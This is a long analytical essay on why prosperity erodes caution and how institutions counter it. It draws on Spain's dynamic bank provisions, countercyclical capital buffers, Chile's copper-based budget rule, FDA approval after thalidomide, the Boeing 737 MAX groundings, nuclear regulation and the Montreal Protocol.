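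Costa and Kahn (2004) found a similar pattern in the extra wages that Americans received for dangerous jobs between 1940 and 1980. The value of a life implied by these wages rose by 1.5% to 1.7% for every 1% rise in national income per person.

American law changed in the same direction. Income per person rose by about a third during the 1960s, and by the end of 1972 Congress had passed major new laws on air pollution, water pollution, workplace safety and dangerous consumer products. Accidents helped too, including a large oil spill off Santa Barbara in January 1969 and a fire that June on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Cleveland. But the Cuyahoga had burned several times before, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage while attracting much less national attention. This suggests that a richer public reacted more strongly to the same kind of event.

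### General prosperity and prosperity credited to a technology

These findings may be compatible if the source of the prosperity matters. General prosperity gives people more to protect and more money to protect it with. But when people credit their prosperity to one technology, they have a reason to trust it, and restraining it seems to threaten their income. A society could then become more cautious about most dangers but less cautious about the technology making it rich.

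Some evidence supports this distinction. Kahn and Kotchen (2011) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, its residents searched online for "global warming" less and became less supportive of climate policy. Hard times seemed to reduce concern about a danger that had not caused them. Baron and Xiong found that their banking result came from growth in lending, not from changes in the size of the economy. General optimism about bank shares, measured by low dividends relative to prices, predicted lower returns but not more crashes. Baron and Xiong also suggest that lending booms may have been less harmful to shareholders in the decades around 1950 because productivity was growing fast and governments regulated banks tightly.

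However, the banking evidence cannot separate the effects of trust in lending from the effects of lending itself, because more loans can lead to more losses even if nobody's attitude changes.

Cars are a difficult case for the distinction. Few products deserved more credit for America's prosperity, and sales reached a record in 1965. Yet Congress imposed federal safety standards on cars in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader criticised the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and ordered deep cuts in exhaust pollution in 1970. By then, nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and people in Los Angeles could see the smog. Being credited with prosperity may protect a technology less when its harm is already visible. The distinction is therefore more plausible for tail risks and delayed harms, where people must judge the danger without seeing much of it.

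### How a disaster gets onto the agenda

A crash quickly changes what people expect. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (2020), a study based on investor surveys, found that nearly all investors lowered their expected returns after a crash. Those who had been most optimistic lowered theirs most and sold the most shares, though selling after a crash is different from taking precautions against the next one.

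The political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how disasters affect politics in *After Disaster* (1997). He used the term "focusing event" for a disaster that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful to an identifiable place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event gives people who already want change a chance that defenders of the existing rules cannot easily block. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. Within 17 months, Congress passed a strict law that also required tankers to have double hulls in future.

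Birkland found that the response to a disaster depends on who is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes, and after each one they could propose ways to reduce future damage. No comparable group of experts worked on hurricane policy, and Congress mostly debated relief. A near miss may even lead to limits on regulators. Weeks after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, Congress stopped Brooksley Born's Commodity Futures Trading Commission from writing new rules on derivatives.

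### Relief and preparation

Even when a disaster gets attention, politicians may have little incentive to prevent the next one. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, not for spending on preparation. Yet a dollar of preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total.

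This could be because relief often reaches people as a direct payment, whereas preparation usually pays for something shared, such as flood protection. The benefits of preparation are also hard to see, and a levee may not stop a flood until after the president who funded it has left office.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities supported spending more on it, even if that meant less money for relief or higher taxes. Ballot measures on prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and his colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention because journalists cover relief after a disaster. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention.

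Both studies could be right, since voters may want prevention and still fail to reward a president for a project they have never heard of. In that case, publicity might be enough to encourage prevention, whereas a government whose voters do not care about it may need rules that commit it to prevention in advance.

Living through a disaster does not seem to determine whether people support preparation. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research which found that opposition came mainly from a lack of information about the advantages of preparing, and that a lack of experience with disasters did not explain it.

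### Financial rules after crashes and in booms

Financial regulation often tightens after a crash and loosens during the next boom. The legal scholar John Coffee called this the "regulatory sine curve" in a 2012 article on the American reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. His explanation resembles Olson's in that scattered investors face an organised industry, but he adds that politicians can gain support by championing investors after a crash. When public anger fades, the industry regains its advantage.

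Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found the same pattern in *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), which examines ten booms and busts since the eighteenth century. Governments often encouraged the boom with looser rules, cheaper credit or lighter supervision. They tightened the rules after the bust, but the tighter rules did not always last through the next boom. Dagher chose famous disasters, so his cases cannot show how often governments loosened rules and no crisis followed.

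Recent American bank regulation is another example. In 2010 Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, after years of recovery, it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion at the end of 2022, failed in March 2023. Haufler and Kassner (2026) trace the failure to biased beliefs about interest rates, while the Federal Reserve, in its own review, also blamed weaker supervision after the 2018 law. The two causes may have reinforced each other, because supervisors are supposed to catch confident bankers' mistakes.

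Loosening is sometimes justified. Romano, another legal scholar, argues that legislators who act during a crisis know too little about its causes and write poor laws. She would have such laws expire after a few years unless Congress renews them. Coffee replies that the industry would then only have to wait until the public lost interest. Romano is right that haste produces errors, but legislators who review the laws during a boom may remove good rules along with bad ones.

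### Why slow harms rarely cause a scandal

Delayed harms have almost none of the features of a focusing event. The victims fall ill one at a time, in different places and often with diseases that also have other causes. Pollution from coal power killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010. If they had died in airliner crashes instead, there would have been a crash with about 250 deaths every week, and the airline industry would probably have faced drastic restraint within a year.

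A sudden event can draw attention to the wrong part of a slow hazard. After the Bayway deaths, New York State banned the concentrated lead additive but still allowed the diluted fuel, which did more harm.

Slow harms sometimes become visible suddenly because somebody finds a way to show them. Maps of the ozone hole showed people the damage, and the 1982 documentary about Alice Jefferson showed British viewers one identifiable victim of asbestos. In both cases, restraint depended partly on when somebody happened to take the measurements or make the film.

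### Evidence that would settle the question

To test whether booms cause neglect, researchers need booms that begin for reasons unrelated to anyone's caution, such as a distant war that raises the price of oil. They could compare oil-producing regions with regions where incomes rose equally fast for other reasons. Each year they would record spending on safety and ask residents, managers and inspectors how likely a serious accident was and how much damage it would do.

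If caution about oil fell only in the oil regions, the source of the prosperity would seem to matter. If it fell equally in both groups, prosperity in general would be the more likely cause. If people in the oil regions still estimated the danger accurately but spent less on safety, they would be knowingly taking the risk.

Researchers could use hurricanes for a similar test of whether disasters restore caution, because chance largely decides which of two neighbouring counties a storm hits. They could compare building codes, insurance and prevention budgets in the two counties over the next twenty years to see whether the storm had an effect and how long the effect lasted. For financial rules, they would need a list of all large lending booms, including those that ended without a crisis, and the date of every rule change. Dagher's account would be much stronger if governments had loosened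 rules more often in the booms that ended in a crisis than in the others.

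## Rules that build protection during good years

Governments tend to relax financial rules during booms, when the danger seems remote. Some have tried to prevent this with countercyclical rules, which require more saving or protection in good years and allow it to be drawn down in bad ones. Spain applied such a rule to its banks before the 2008 crisis, and Chile has applied one to government spending since 2000. Banking supervisors added a similar rule to international standards in 2010.

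### How Spain made its banks save

Banks expect some loans to fail, so they set aside part of their profits, called provisions, to cover the losses. Traditionally they made most provisions only once a particular loan was in trouble, so they set aside little in a boom, when they could easily afford it, and a great deal in a recession. In 1999 Spanish banks had the lowest provisions relative to their loans in the OECD.

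In 2000 the Bank of Spain, which supervises the country's banks, introduced "dynamic provisions". Suppose a bank has 1,000 in loans and loses an average of 10 a year on them over a full cycle of boom and recession. In a good year it loses only 3, but it must still deduct 10 from its profits, and the other 7 goes into a fund. After six good years the fund holds 42. If a recession then raises losses to 25 a year, the bank still deducts 10 and takes the other 15 from the fund, which lasts almost three years. If losses reach 60 a year, the fund runs out within a year.

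The real formula also required a contribution for each new loan, with higher rates for riskier kinds, and it set a minimum and a maximum for the fund. Estrada and Saurina's *Spanish Boom-Bust and Macroprudential Policy* describes the rule as "fully automatic", because officials did not have to decide each year whether the boom had become dangerous. The contributions took around 15–20% of each bank's net operating income, and banks at first resisted them. At the peak of the boom, the fund equaled 1.1% of all loans.

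### What the reserves did to lending

Lending often falls in a recession because companies want to borrow less, so a fall in loans does not show that banks have become less willing to lend. In *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) therefore compared loans to the same company from different banks. The same formula applied to all banks but required more from some than from others because they made different kinds of loans. The researchers followed more than 100,000 firms using the Bank of Spain's register, which records almost every business loan above €6,000.

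When the rule began, banks that had to save more cut their lending to a given firm more than other banks did. But within about nine months, firms had replaced the missing credit, mostly by borrowing elsewhere. The researchers found no effect on firms' total assets, employment or survival in the boom years. In an earlier working paper, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) concluded that the rule "did little to stop the credit boom".

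In the crisis, firms could not switch banks as easily because lenders approved far fewer applications from new customers, so a bank's reserves made a lasting difference. Each extra percentage point of reserves raised credit to a bank's business customers by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6, and their chance of survival by 1. But a one-point difference in reserves is very large, since the average fund was only 1.17% of a bank's assets. A more typical gap between two banks was about a quarter of a point, which corresponds to roughly 2 points of credit.

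Two of the four researchers worked for the Bank of Spain, which had designed the rule, but they reported its failure to restrain the boom as clearly as its later benefits. Their comparison accounts for differences between borrowers, but it cannot fully rule out that banks with larger reserves were better run in ways the data did not capture.

### Why Spain still had a crisis

The reserves were far too small. Spanish banks had almost €26 billion in the fund when the crisis began (Baudino, Herrera and Restoy, 2023, *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain*). Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, puts the banks' total provisions for losses from 2008 to 2014 at €290 billion, or 17.1% of the loans outstanding at the start. The fund covered about 9% of that total. Rescuing the banks cost around €80 billion, and taxpayers paid nearly three quarters of it.

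The Bank of Spain had based the formula on losses from the 1993 recession, then the country's worst in thirty years. National output fell by a little over 1% in that recession, but by 3.6% in 2009 alone and another 3.3% over 2012 and 2013. Bank loans to builders and property developers had also risen from 10% of national income in 1999 to 42% in 2007, so losses from an earlier and much smaller property boom were a poor guide to later losses.

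The formula also treated banks with similar kinds of loans alike, however carefully they had chosen their borrowers. Many of the worst losses came from savings banks, which had no shareholders and were open to political influence. By the end of the crisis, some banks had made provisions equal to 4% of their loans and others 48%. The formula used an average of past losses, so it could not distinguish the weakest banks from the rest, though a supervisor could have examined how those banks were lending.

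Other policies were pushing credit up. Spain had joined the euro in 1999, and the European Central Bank set interest rates for the whole currency area. Estrada and Saurina calculate that from 1999 to 2008 the rate averaged 3.8 percentage points below what a standard formula recommended for Spain. A reserve worth about 1% of loans could do little to offset the effect of these policies on credit.

The rule also weakened during the boom. From 2005, European accounting standards required listed companies to report only losses that had already occurred, partly so that investors could see a bank's true profits. To comply, the Bank of Spain lowered the fund's ceiling. Banks reduced their reserves once, and the reserves then stayed roughly level as a share of loans while the boom continued. Because the change had a respectable accounting reason, nobody had to argue that the danger had passed.

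Officials might not have done better without the formula, which at least made banks save something. Baudino and colleagues report that Spanish and international institutions had thoroughly documented the country's debts and overpriced housing by then. But these institutions usually considered a gradual adjustment most likely, and apparently none predicted the sudden collapse.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

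International regulators adopted a similar idea in 2010, but left more to judgement. Their buffer consists of capital, the shareholders' money and retained profits that absorb a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. National authorities can require extra capital when credit is growing too fast and remove the requirement in a downturn. The requirement is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

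Their main guide is the credit gap, which measures how far the ratio of credit to national income is above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until the gap reaches 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5% at a gap of 10 points. If credit is 160% of national income and its trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

Many authorities, including the Federal Reserve, kept the rate at zero throughout the 2010s. The credit gap itself was one reason. A large boom pulls up the trend, which comes down only slowly after the crash, so new lending looks moderate by comparison. In Spain, credit to households and businesses rose from 103% of national income at the beginning of 1999 to 206% at the end of 2007. Suppose it then falls to 150% while the trend stands at 180%. Even if credit started growing fast again, the guide would suggest no buffer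 until credit was more than two percentage points above the trend.

The law was another obstacle in some places because it allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive, so in effect the authority had to prove that it was. Even where the law was more flexible, officials had to take the unpopular step of raising the requirement while banks looked healthy. Estrada and Saurina mention the risk of "inaction bias" among national authorities. A minority of authorities, including those in Sweden, Norway and Hong Kong, did raise the rate.

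Authorities normally give banks up to a year to meet a higher capital requirement, whereas a reduction takes effect at once. The delay gives banks time to raise money, but if an authority recognises a boom only in its last year, the crash may come before banks have raised enough.

### A positive rate in normal times

Covid exposed another weakness of buffers designed for credit booms. The pandemic had nothing to do with excessive lending, so such a buffer might well have been at zero when Covid struck, leaving authorities with nothing to release. Banks may hold other capital, but they often hesitate to let it fall below a regulatory threshold in a crisis. They may be more willing to keep lending if authorities explicitly lower the threshold.

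Several countries have therefore adopted a "positive neutral" rate, which applies when risks seem neither high nor low. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that had introduced one or were doing so. The committee, which writes the international standards, allows such a rate but does not require it. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that excessive credit growth was no longer a precondition for the buffer.

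| Jurisdiction | Normal rate | Date set for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1% | January 2023 |
| Sweden | 2% | June 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | July 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2% | May 2024 |
| South Africa (proposed) | 1% | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2% | September 2026 |
| Spain | 1% | October 2026 |

On this timetable, most of the 17 would have reached their target by the end of 2025, and Poland, Greece and Spain would follow in the autumn of 2026. Spain was among the last, although it had pioneered the idea of saving in good years. Its provisioning rule ended in 2016.

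The change matters because under the original approach the buffer usually stayed at zero if officials did nothing, whereas a country that has phased in a positive rate keeps its protection by default. Officials no longer have to identify a boom in time, which is hard even with good data because the best warning signals for financial crises produce many false alarms.

A normal rate of 1% or 2% may still be too low for a severe crisis. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. Most of the positive rates are also too recent to have been tested in a major banking crisis, so the case for them rests largely on models and the experience of 2020.

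### Chile's copper rule

Chile's government earns much of its income from copper, and copper prices swing widely. Many governments in this position spend freely when prices are high and make cuts in recessions, when public spending would help most. Since 2000, Chile has tried to base its spending on structural revenue, which is what it would earn if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were growing at its normal pace.

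Suppose the state collects $3 billion for every dollar in the price of a pound of copper, and experts expect the price to average $1.50 over the next ten years. If copper sells for $3.50, the state collects $10.5 billion but bases its budget on $4.5 billion and saves the other $6 billion. If the price falls to $1, the state collects only $3 billion but can still spend $4.5 billion by using its savings.

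A finance minister who wanted to spend more could justify it by predicting a higher copper price, so Chile leaves that estimate to a panel of independent experts. Another panel estimates the economy's normal output. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel (2011) attributes Chile's success more to leaving these estimates to the panels than to the rule itself.

He tested the argument on official forecasts from 33 countries. Governments were on average too optimistic about their budgets and economic growth, though Chile avoided this problem. The errors were larger for years further ahead and during booms, when governments decide how much of a windfall to save.

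Frankel also found that forecasts were more optimistic among European governments subject to the European Union's budget rules, which limit deficits to 3% of national income. Suppose national income is 100 and a government expects revenue of 40, so it may plan to spend up to 43. To spend 44, it can either find a saving of 1 elsewhere or raise its revenue forecast to 41. Raising the forecast lets it avoid the saving, at least until actual revenue is known. A strict limit can therefore make forecasts worse if the government bound by it also writes the forecasts.

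Saving was politically difficult even in Chile. In June 2008 President Michelle Bachelet had low approval ratings, particularly for her handling of the economy. Frankel attributes this largely to resentment that her government had refused to spend soaring copper receipts. Copper prices collapsed later that year, and in 2009 the government used its savings to support the economy. Bachelet left office in March 2010 with approval above 80%. Voters rewarded the relief more readily than the saving that paid for it, a pattern also seen in studies of American disaster spending.

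### How Chile's rule weakened

Chile's government, not the expert panels, decided how much the country should save overall. It did so by setting a target for the structural balance, the gap between structural revenue and spending. The original target was a surplus of 1% of national income. The government lowered it to 0.5% for 2008 and to zero for 2009, when its emergency spending produced a substantial structural deficit.

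There was a good case for spending more in a recession, but later governments did not restore the old target. They planned structural deficits, promised to shrink them, and several times postponed or missed their goals. A 2006 law required each new president to announce a target but set no penalty for missing it. Spending rose sharply after the mass protests of 2019 and again in the pandemic. In 2024 the structural deficit exceeded the target by more than a percentage point of national income, partly because the finance ministry, which still made its own revenue forecasts, had greatly overestimated tax revenue.

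Public debt rose from about 4% of national income in 2007 to about 42% in 2024. That is still low by rich-country standards, and some of the borrowing paid for pandemic aid. The rule no longer produced the large savings of its first decade, though. Independent experts had stopped governments from manipulating the copper forecast, but successive governments loosened the rule through the parts they still controlled.

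### Independent central banks

Delegating unpopular decisions is an old idea. Politicians are often tempted to cut interest rates before an election, because the growth comes quickly and the inflation comes later. Many countries have therefore given control of rates to central bankers whom ministers cannot easily dismiss. Britain did so in 1997, although its government still sets the inflation target.

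In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no slower growth. The lower inflation may not be due entirely to independence, since a public that strongly dislikes inflation may also support an independent central bank.

Inflation is also an easier problem than a tail risk. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so a mistake usually becomes visible within a year or two. A central bank that is too relaxed about a possible financial crash may see nothing wrong for twenty years. Independence does not prevent overconfidence either. Alan Greenspan's Federal Reserve was independent, and he opposed new rules on derivatives even though he knew prosperity could hide their risks.

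### What the stronger rules had in common

Four design features help explain why some of these rules held better than others: a measurable trigger, a default that takes effect without a new decision, forecasts by outsiders, and protection from override.

| Rule | Trigger | What happens by default | Who makes the estimates | How governments or officials can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's reserves | Loan growth and current losses | Banks save, up to a ceiling | Formula based on past losses | Change the formula |
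| Capital buffer, original design | Credit gap, as a guide | Rate usually stays at zero | The authority | Decline to raise the rate |
| Capital buffer with a positive normal rate | None needed for the normal rate | Buffer stays in place | The authority | Lower the normal rate |
| Chile's budget rule | Long-run copper price and normal output | Government saves the windfall | Independent panels for the main estimates | Choose an easier target |
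| European deficit limit | Deficit above 3% of national income | Government follows its own budget plan | Mostly the government | Forecast too much revenue |

Making saving the default seems to have mattered most. Spanish banks disliked their rule but saved under it for years, because stopping would have required a decision. The original capital buffer had a measurable trigger too, but officials had to act on it, and many never did. A trigger also has to measure the right thing, and the credit gap was precise but misleading after a large boom.

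Protecting a rule from override is harder, because a good rule must allow quick release in a crisis. In late 2008 the Bank of Spain lowered the minimum size of the reserve fund so that banks could use more of it. Jiménez and colleagues found in their working paper that firms borrowing from the banks closest to the old minimum then received about 6 percentage points more credit than other firms. This override helped, whereas lowering the ceiling in 2005 had weakened the rule during a boom. A better design might allow immediate release in a downturn but require a vote and a long delay before anyone could loosen the rule in good years.

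These few rules operated in different circumstances, so the four features are a plausible but untested interpretation. The evidence is strongest for using outside forecasters, because Frankel found the bias they are meant to prevent in a sample of 33 countries. Even so, Chile is the main example of a country using them to prevent it.

### Misfires, costs, leaks and consent

A rule can build reserves that are too small, as Spain's were, or too large, if its designers misjudge the future. Chile's experts expected copper to average about $1 a pound over the ten years from 2006, but it averaged more than $3. Better forecasts would have let the government spend more on schools and hospitals in those years without breaking the rule. Because the forecast was too low, Chile had unusually large savings when the crisis came, so the rule's early success was partly accidental.

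The effect on growth is harder to judge. Suppose a bank's shareholders expect a return of 10% and its lenders charge 4%. One extra percentage point of capital on a €100 loan replaces €1 of borrowed money with €1 from shareholders, which costs the bank 6 cents more a year. If the bank passes this on in full, the loan's interest rate rises by only 0.06 percentage points. The cost could be higher if the bank cannot raise capital and reduces its lending instead.

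Spain's reserves seem to answer the objection about growth, since they did firms no measurable harm during the boom. But firms avoided harm by borrowing elsewhere, so the reserves also did little to slow the boom. A rule strong enough to stop Spain's property boom would have hurt builders, developers and their workers much more, at least at first. The Spanish evidence is stronger for the claim that low-cost rules can help a society survive a crash than for the claim that they can prevent one.

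Borrowers also move to lenders that the rule affects less. Jiménez and colleagues found that borrowers shifted to lenders outside the Spanish rule and to banks it affected only slightly. The international capital buffer partly prevents this, because foreign banks must generally apply the rate set by the borrower's country to loans they make there. But according to the Basel Committee, other countries need not recognise any part of a buffer above 2.5%. If a country set a buffer of 3.5–5%, the level Britain needed in 2007, foreign banks might therefore undercut its own. Lenders that are not banks may escape the requirement altogether.

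The democratic objection to these rules is that unelected experts should not be able to stop voters from spending a windfall or borrowing more for houses. Chileans in 2008 had real needs, and whether those needs mattered more than insurance against a recession was a political question that an economist's estimate of the copper price could not settle. Chile let experts estimate the price and elected politicians decide how much to save. This arrangement let later governments save less, and a legislature that wanted stronger protection would have to make its own decisions harder to reverse.

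## Proof before sale, independent investigation and liability

Spain's reserve rules and Chile's budget rule required more saving in good years than in bad ones. Other institutions try to hold a technology to the same standard every year. Some make companies prove a product is safe before selling it, some investigate every accident, and some make companies pay for the harm they cause. They differ in who has to prove what, and in whether anyone can stop a profitable product.

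### How thalidomide changed American drug approval

In 1937 an American manufacturer dissolved an antibacterial drug in a solvent it hadn't tested for safety, and the solvent killed more than 100 people. No federal law had required a safety test. According to the Food and Drug Administration's history of drug applications, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. The agency had two months to object or ask for more data, and could extend this to 180 days. If it did nothing, the drug could go on sale.

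In September 1960 the company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, one of a handful of medical officers at the agency. She had no evidence that the drug was dangerous, but she thought the company's evidence of safety was poor. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says a former FDA officer, Barbara Moulton, told her how to avoid both approving and rejecting the application. On 10 November, as the deadline approached, Kelsey declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period.

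The company's representative telephoned repeatedly and complained to Kelsey's superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, four of whose patients had developed numbness and cramps after taking thalidomide nightly for more than a year. The representative admitted that he had seen it too, but he had not mentioned it to her. That November, doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it there. The FDA estimates that it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number in the United States at 17.

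Those American cases show how little the 1938 law did to control experimental use. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors for supposed trials. In December 1961 it warned only the 37 named in its application, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Americans and Europeans had also taken false reassurance from each other. Merrell pointed to the drug's record in Europe, while a German doctor investigating the birth defects believed that Americans were taking thalidomide widely.

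Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug bill. In July 1962 someone on his side leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, and Congress passed the law that October. Since then, the FDA has had to approve every new drug before it can go on sale. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) later described this as a change from automatic to "affirmative" approval. Companies must show in controlled trials that a drug is both safe and effective. FDA's *Part III* adds that the law gave the agency stricter control over the trials and required patients' informed consent.

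Critics doubt that the new tests would have caught thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the usual laboratory rodents would not have shown the defect and a trial of ordinary size might have missed it. If they are right, Kelsey succeeded because she delayed the drug until evidence arrived from countries already using it. Waiting has this advantage only if some other country uses the drug first.

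### What proof costs

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law did more harm than good. A patient who dies because a useful drug is still in testing, or because nobody thought it worth developing, does not appear in any list of casualties. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports his findings that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of new drugs that did not work. He put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

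The size of the fall depends on which drugs one counts. Critics cited by the Cato Institute reported a drop from about 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60 to 17 in 1965–70, or 66%. The FDA's own table of new active ingredients gives averages of 20 and 13 a year for the same periods, a drop of 36%. Both drops are substantial, but neither figure shows how much of the fall the law caused. The average then rose to 31 a year in the 1990s, when companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

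Some of that recovery followed a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency agreed to answer most applications by a deadline, but a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency missed it. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The loss estimate covers only drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, not harmful drugs that stayed on the market. Still, the lowest estimate of the gain is about three times the highest estimate of the loss.

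This supports Peltzman's claim that delay causes deaths, but not his case against requiring proof, because the reviewers became faster without lowering the standard. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, report that trials and review together take between 6.6 and 13 years, most of it spent on trials rather than review.

So the more important question is how much evidence to demand. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which chance would minimize the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, but below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The European Environment Agency also thinks the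 right level of proof depends on the possible harm, the claimed benefits and the alternatives.

An emergency can also change the balance. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that the accelerated approval of covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It adds that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unsafe or useless ones that the FDA does not control.

### The FDA in 2026

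The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Kelsey's refusal was the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation. A good reputation makes it harder for companies and politicians to overrule an agency, but it does not give the agency more staff or time.

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 of them approved. The programme raised concerns about favouritism towards companies that met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. According to RAPS's *DIA*, Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's new drugs office, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency had shelved the programme, but the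 health department denies this.

The voucher drugs had to meet the same legal standard as any other drug, so the vouchers did not weaken the 1962 law. The pressure fell on the reviewers instead. The agency had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November, after losing many staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In December it was again under an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

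### Aviation and nuclear power

Companies can test a drug on thousands of people, but they can't run a trial to measure how often a new reactor will melt down. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the aviation and nuclear industries make up for this by building precaution into equipment, procedures and training. A manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before an aircraft carries passengers or a reactor starts up, and the regulator can later ground the fleet or close the plant.

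Much of the protection comes from backups. If two safety systems fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together once in a million uses. But if an event such as a flood disables both once in 10,000 uses, the risk of losing both is about a hundred times higher than the designers calculated. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators at once.

Aviation adds investigators who are independent of the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has been fully independent since 1975. It determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can impose them. The separation matters because a regulator that approved a faulty design has a reason to blame the pilot. Investigators study minor failures as well as crashes.

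### The Boeing 737 MAX

These protections failed with the 737 MAX, which Boeing launched in 2011 after Airbus won large orders for a more efficient rival. The MAX's bigger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software to push it down. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor, without the backup that aviation normally relies on. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, and it left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing employees.

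In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA soon estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings within a month, but they had no power to ground the fleet. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day. The FAA did so two days after China and kept it grounded for 20 months.

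Before the second crash, the FAA had all the legal power it needed and its own estimate of the danger, but it was not independent enough of the company's judgement, at a time when airlines had ordered thousands of the aircraft. It acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and grounded the affected aircraft within a day. It also capped Boeing's production at 38 a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. The FAA was then restraining a profitable product with a long waiting list, but it did so after two disasters.

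### Whether nuclear power has too much caution

Parson concedes that such systems may "embed too much precaution", and nuclear power is the usual example. By his figures, even three Chernobyl disasters a year would kill fewer people than American coal pollution did in 2010, so stricter reactor rules can increase deaths if they lead a country to burn more coal.

Precautions can also cause deaths directly. Parson attributes roughly 50 deaths among ill and elderly people to the evacuation around Fukushima, and expects almost none from the radiation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath. But the evacuation is one reason the radiation doses were so low, and officials had to decide before they knew how much radioactive material would escape.

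Defenders of strict rules can reply that the rules are partly responsible for the low death toll. Nobody has run a large reactor fleet under loose rules for long enough to compare. Parson also considers waste and the diversion of material to weapons unresolved. American rules require operators to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, and critics say this standard sets no clear point at which doses are low enough. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to reconsider that approach and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The deadline could remove pointless delay or weaken a useful check, depending on whether the regulator has enough staff to meet it and remains free to reject applications.

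### How the Montreal Protocol speeds up cuts

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol expected their knowledge of CFCs to improve, so they made the treaty easy to tighten. Governments must review it at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Separate panels now cover the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes.

If the reports justify faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already controls, governments can adopt an "adjustment". They try to agree unanimously, but if they cannot, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

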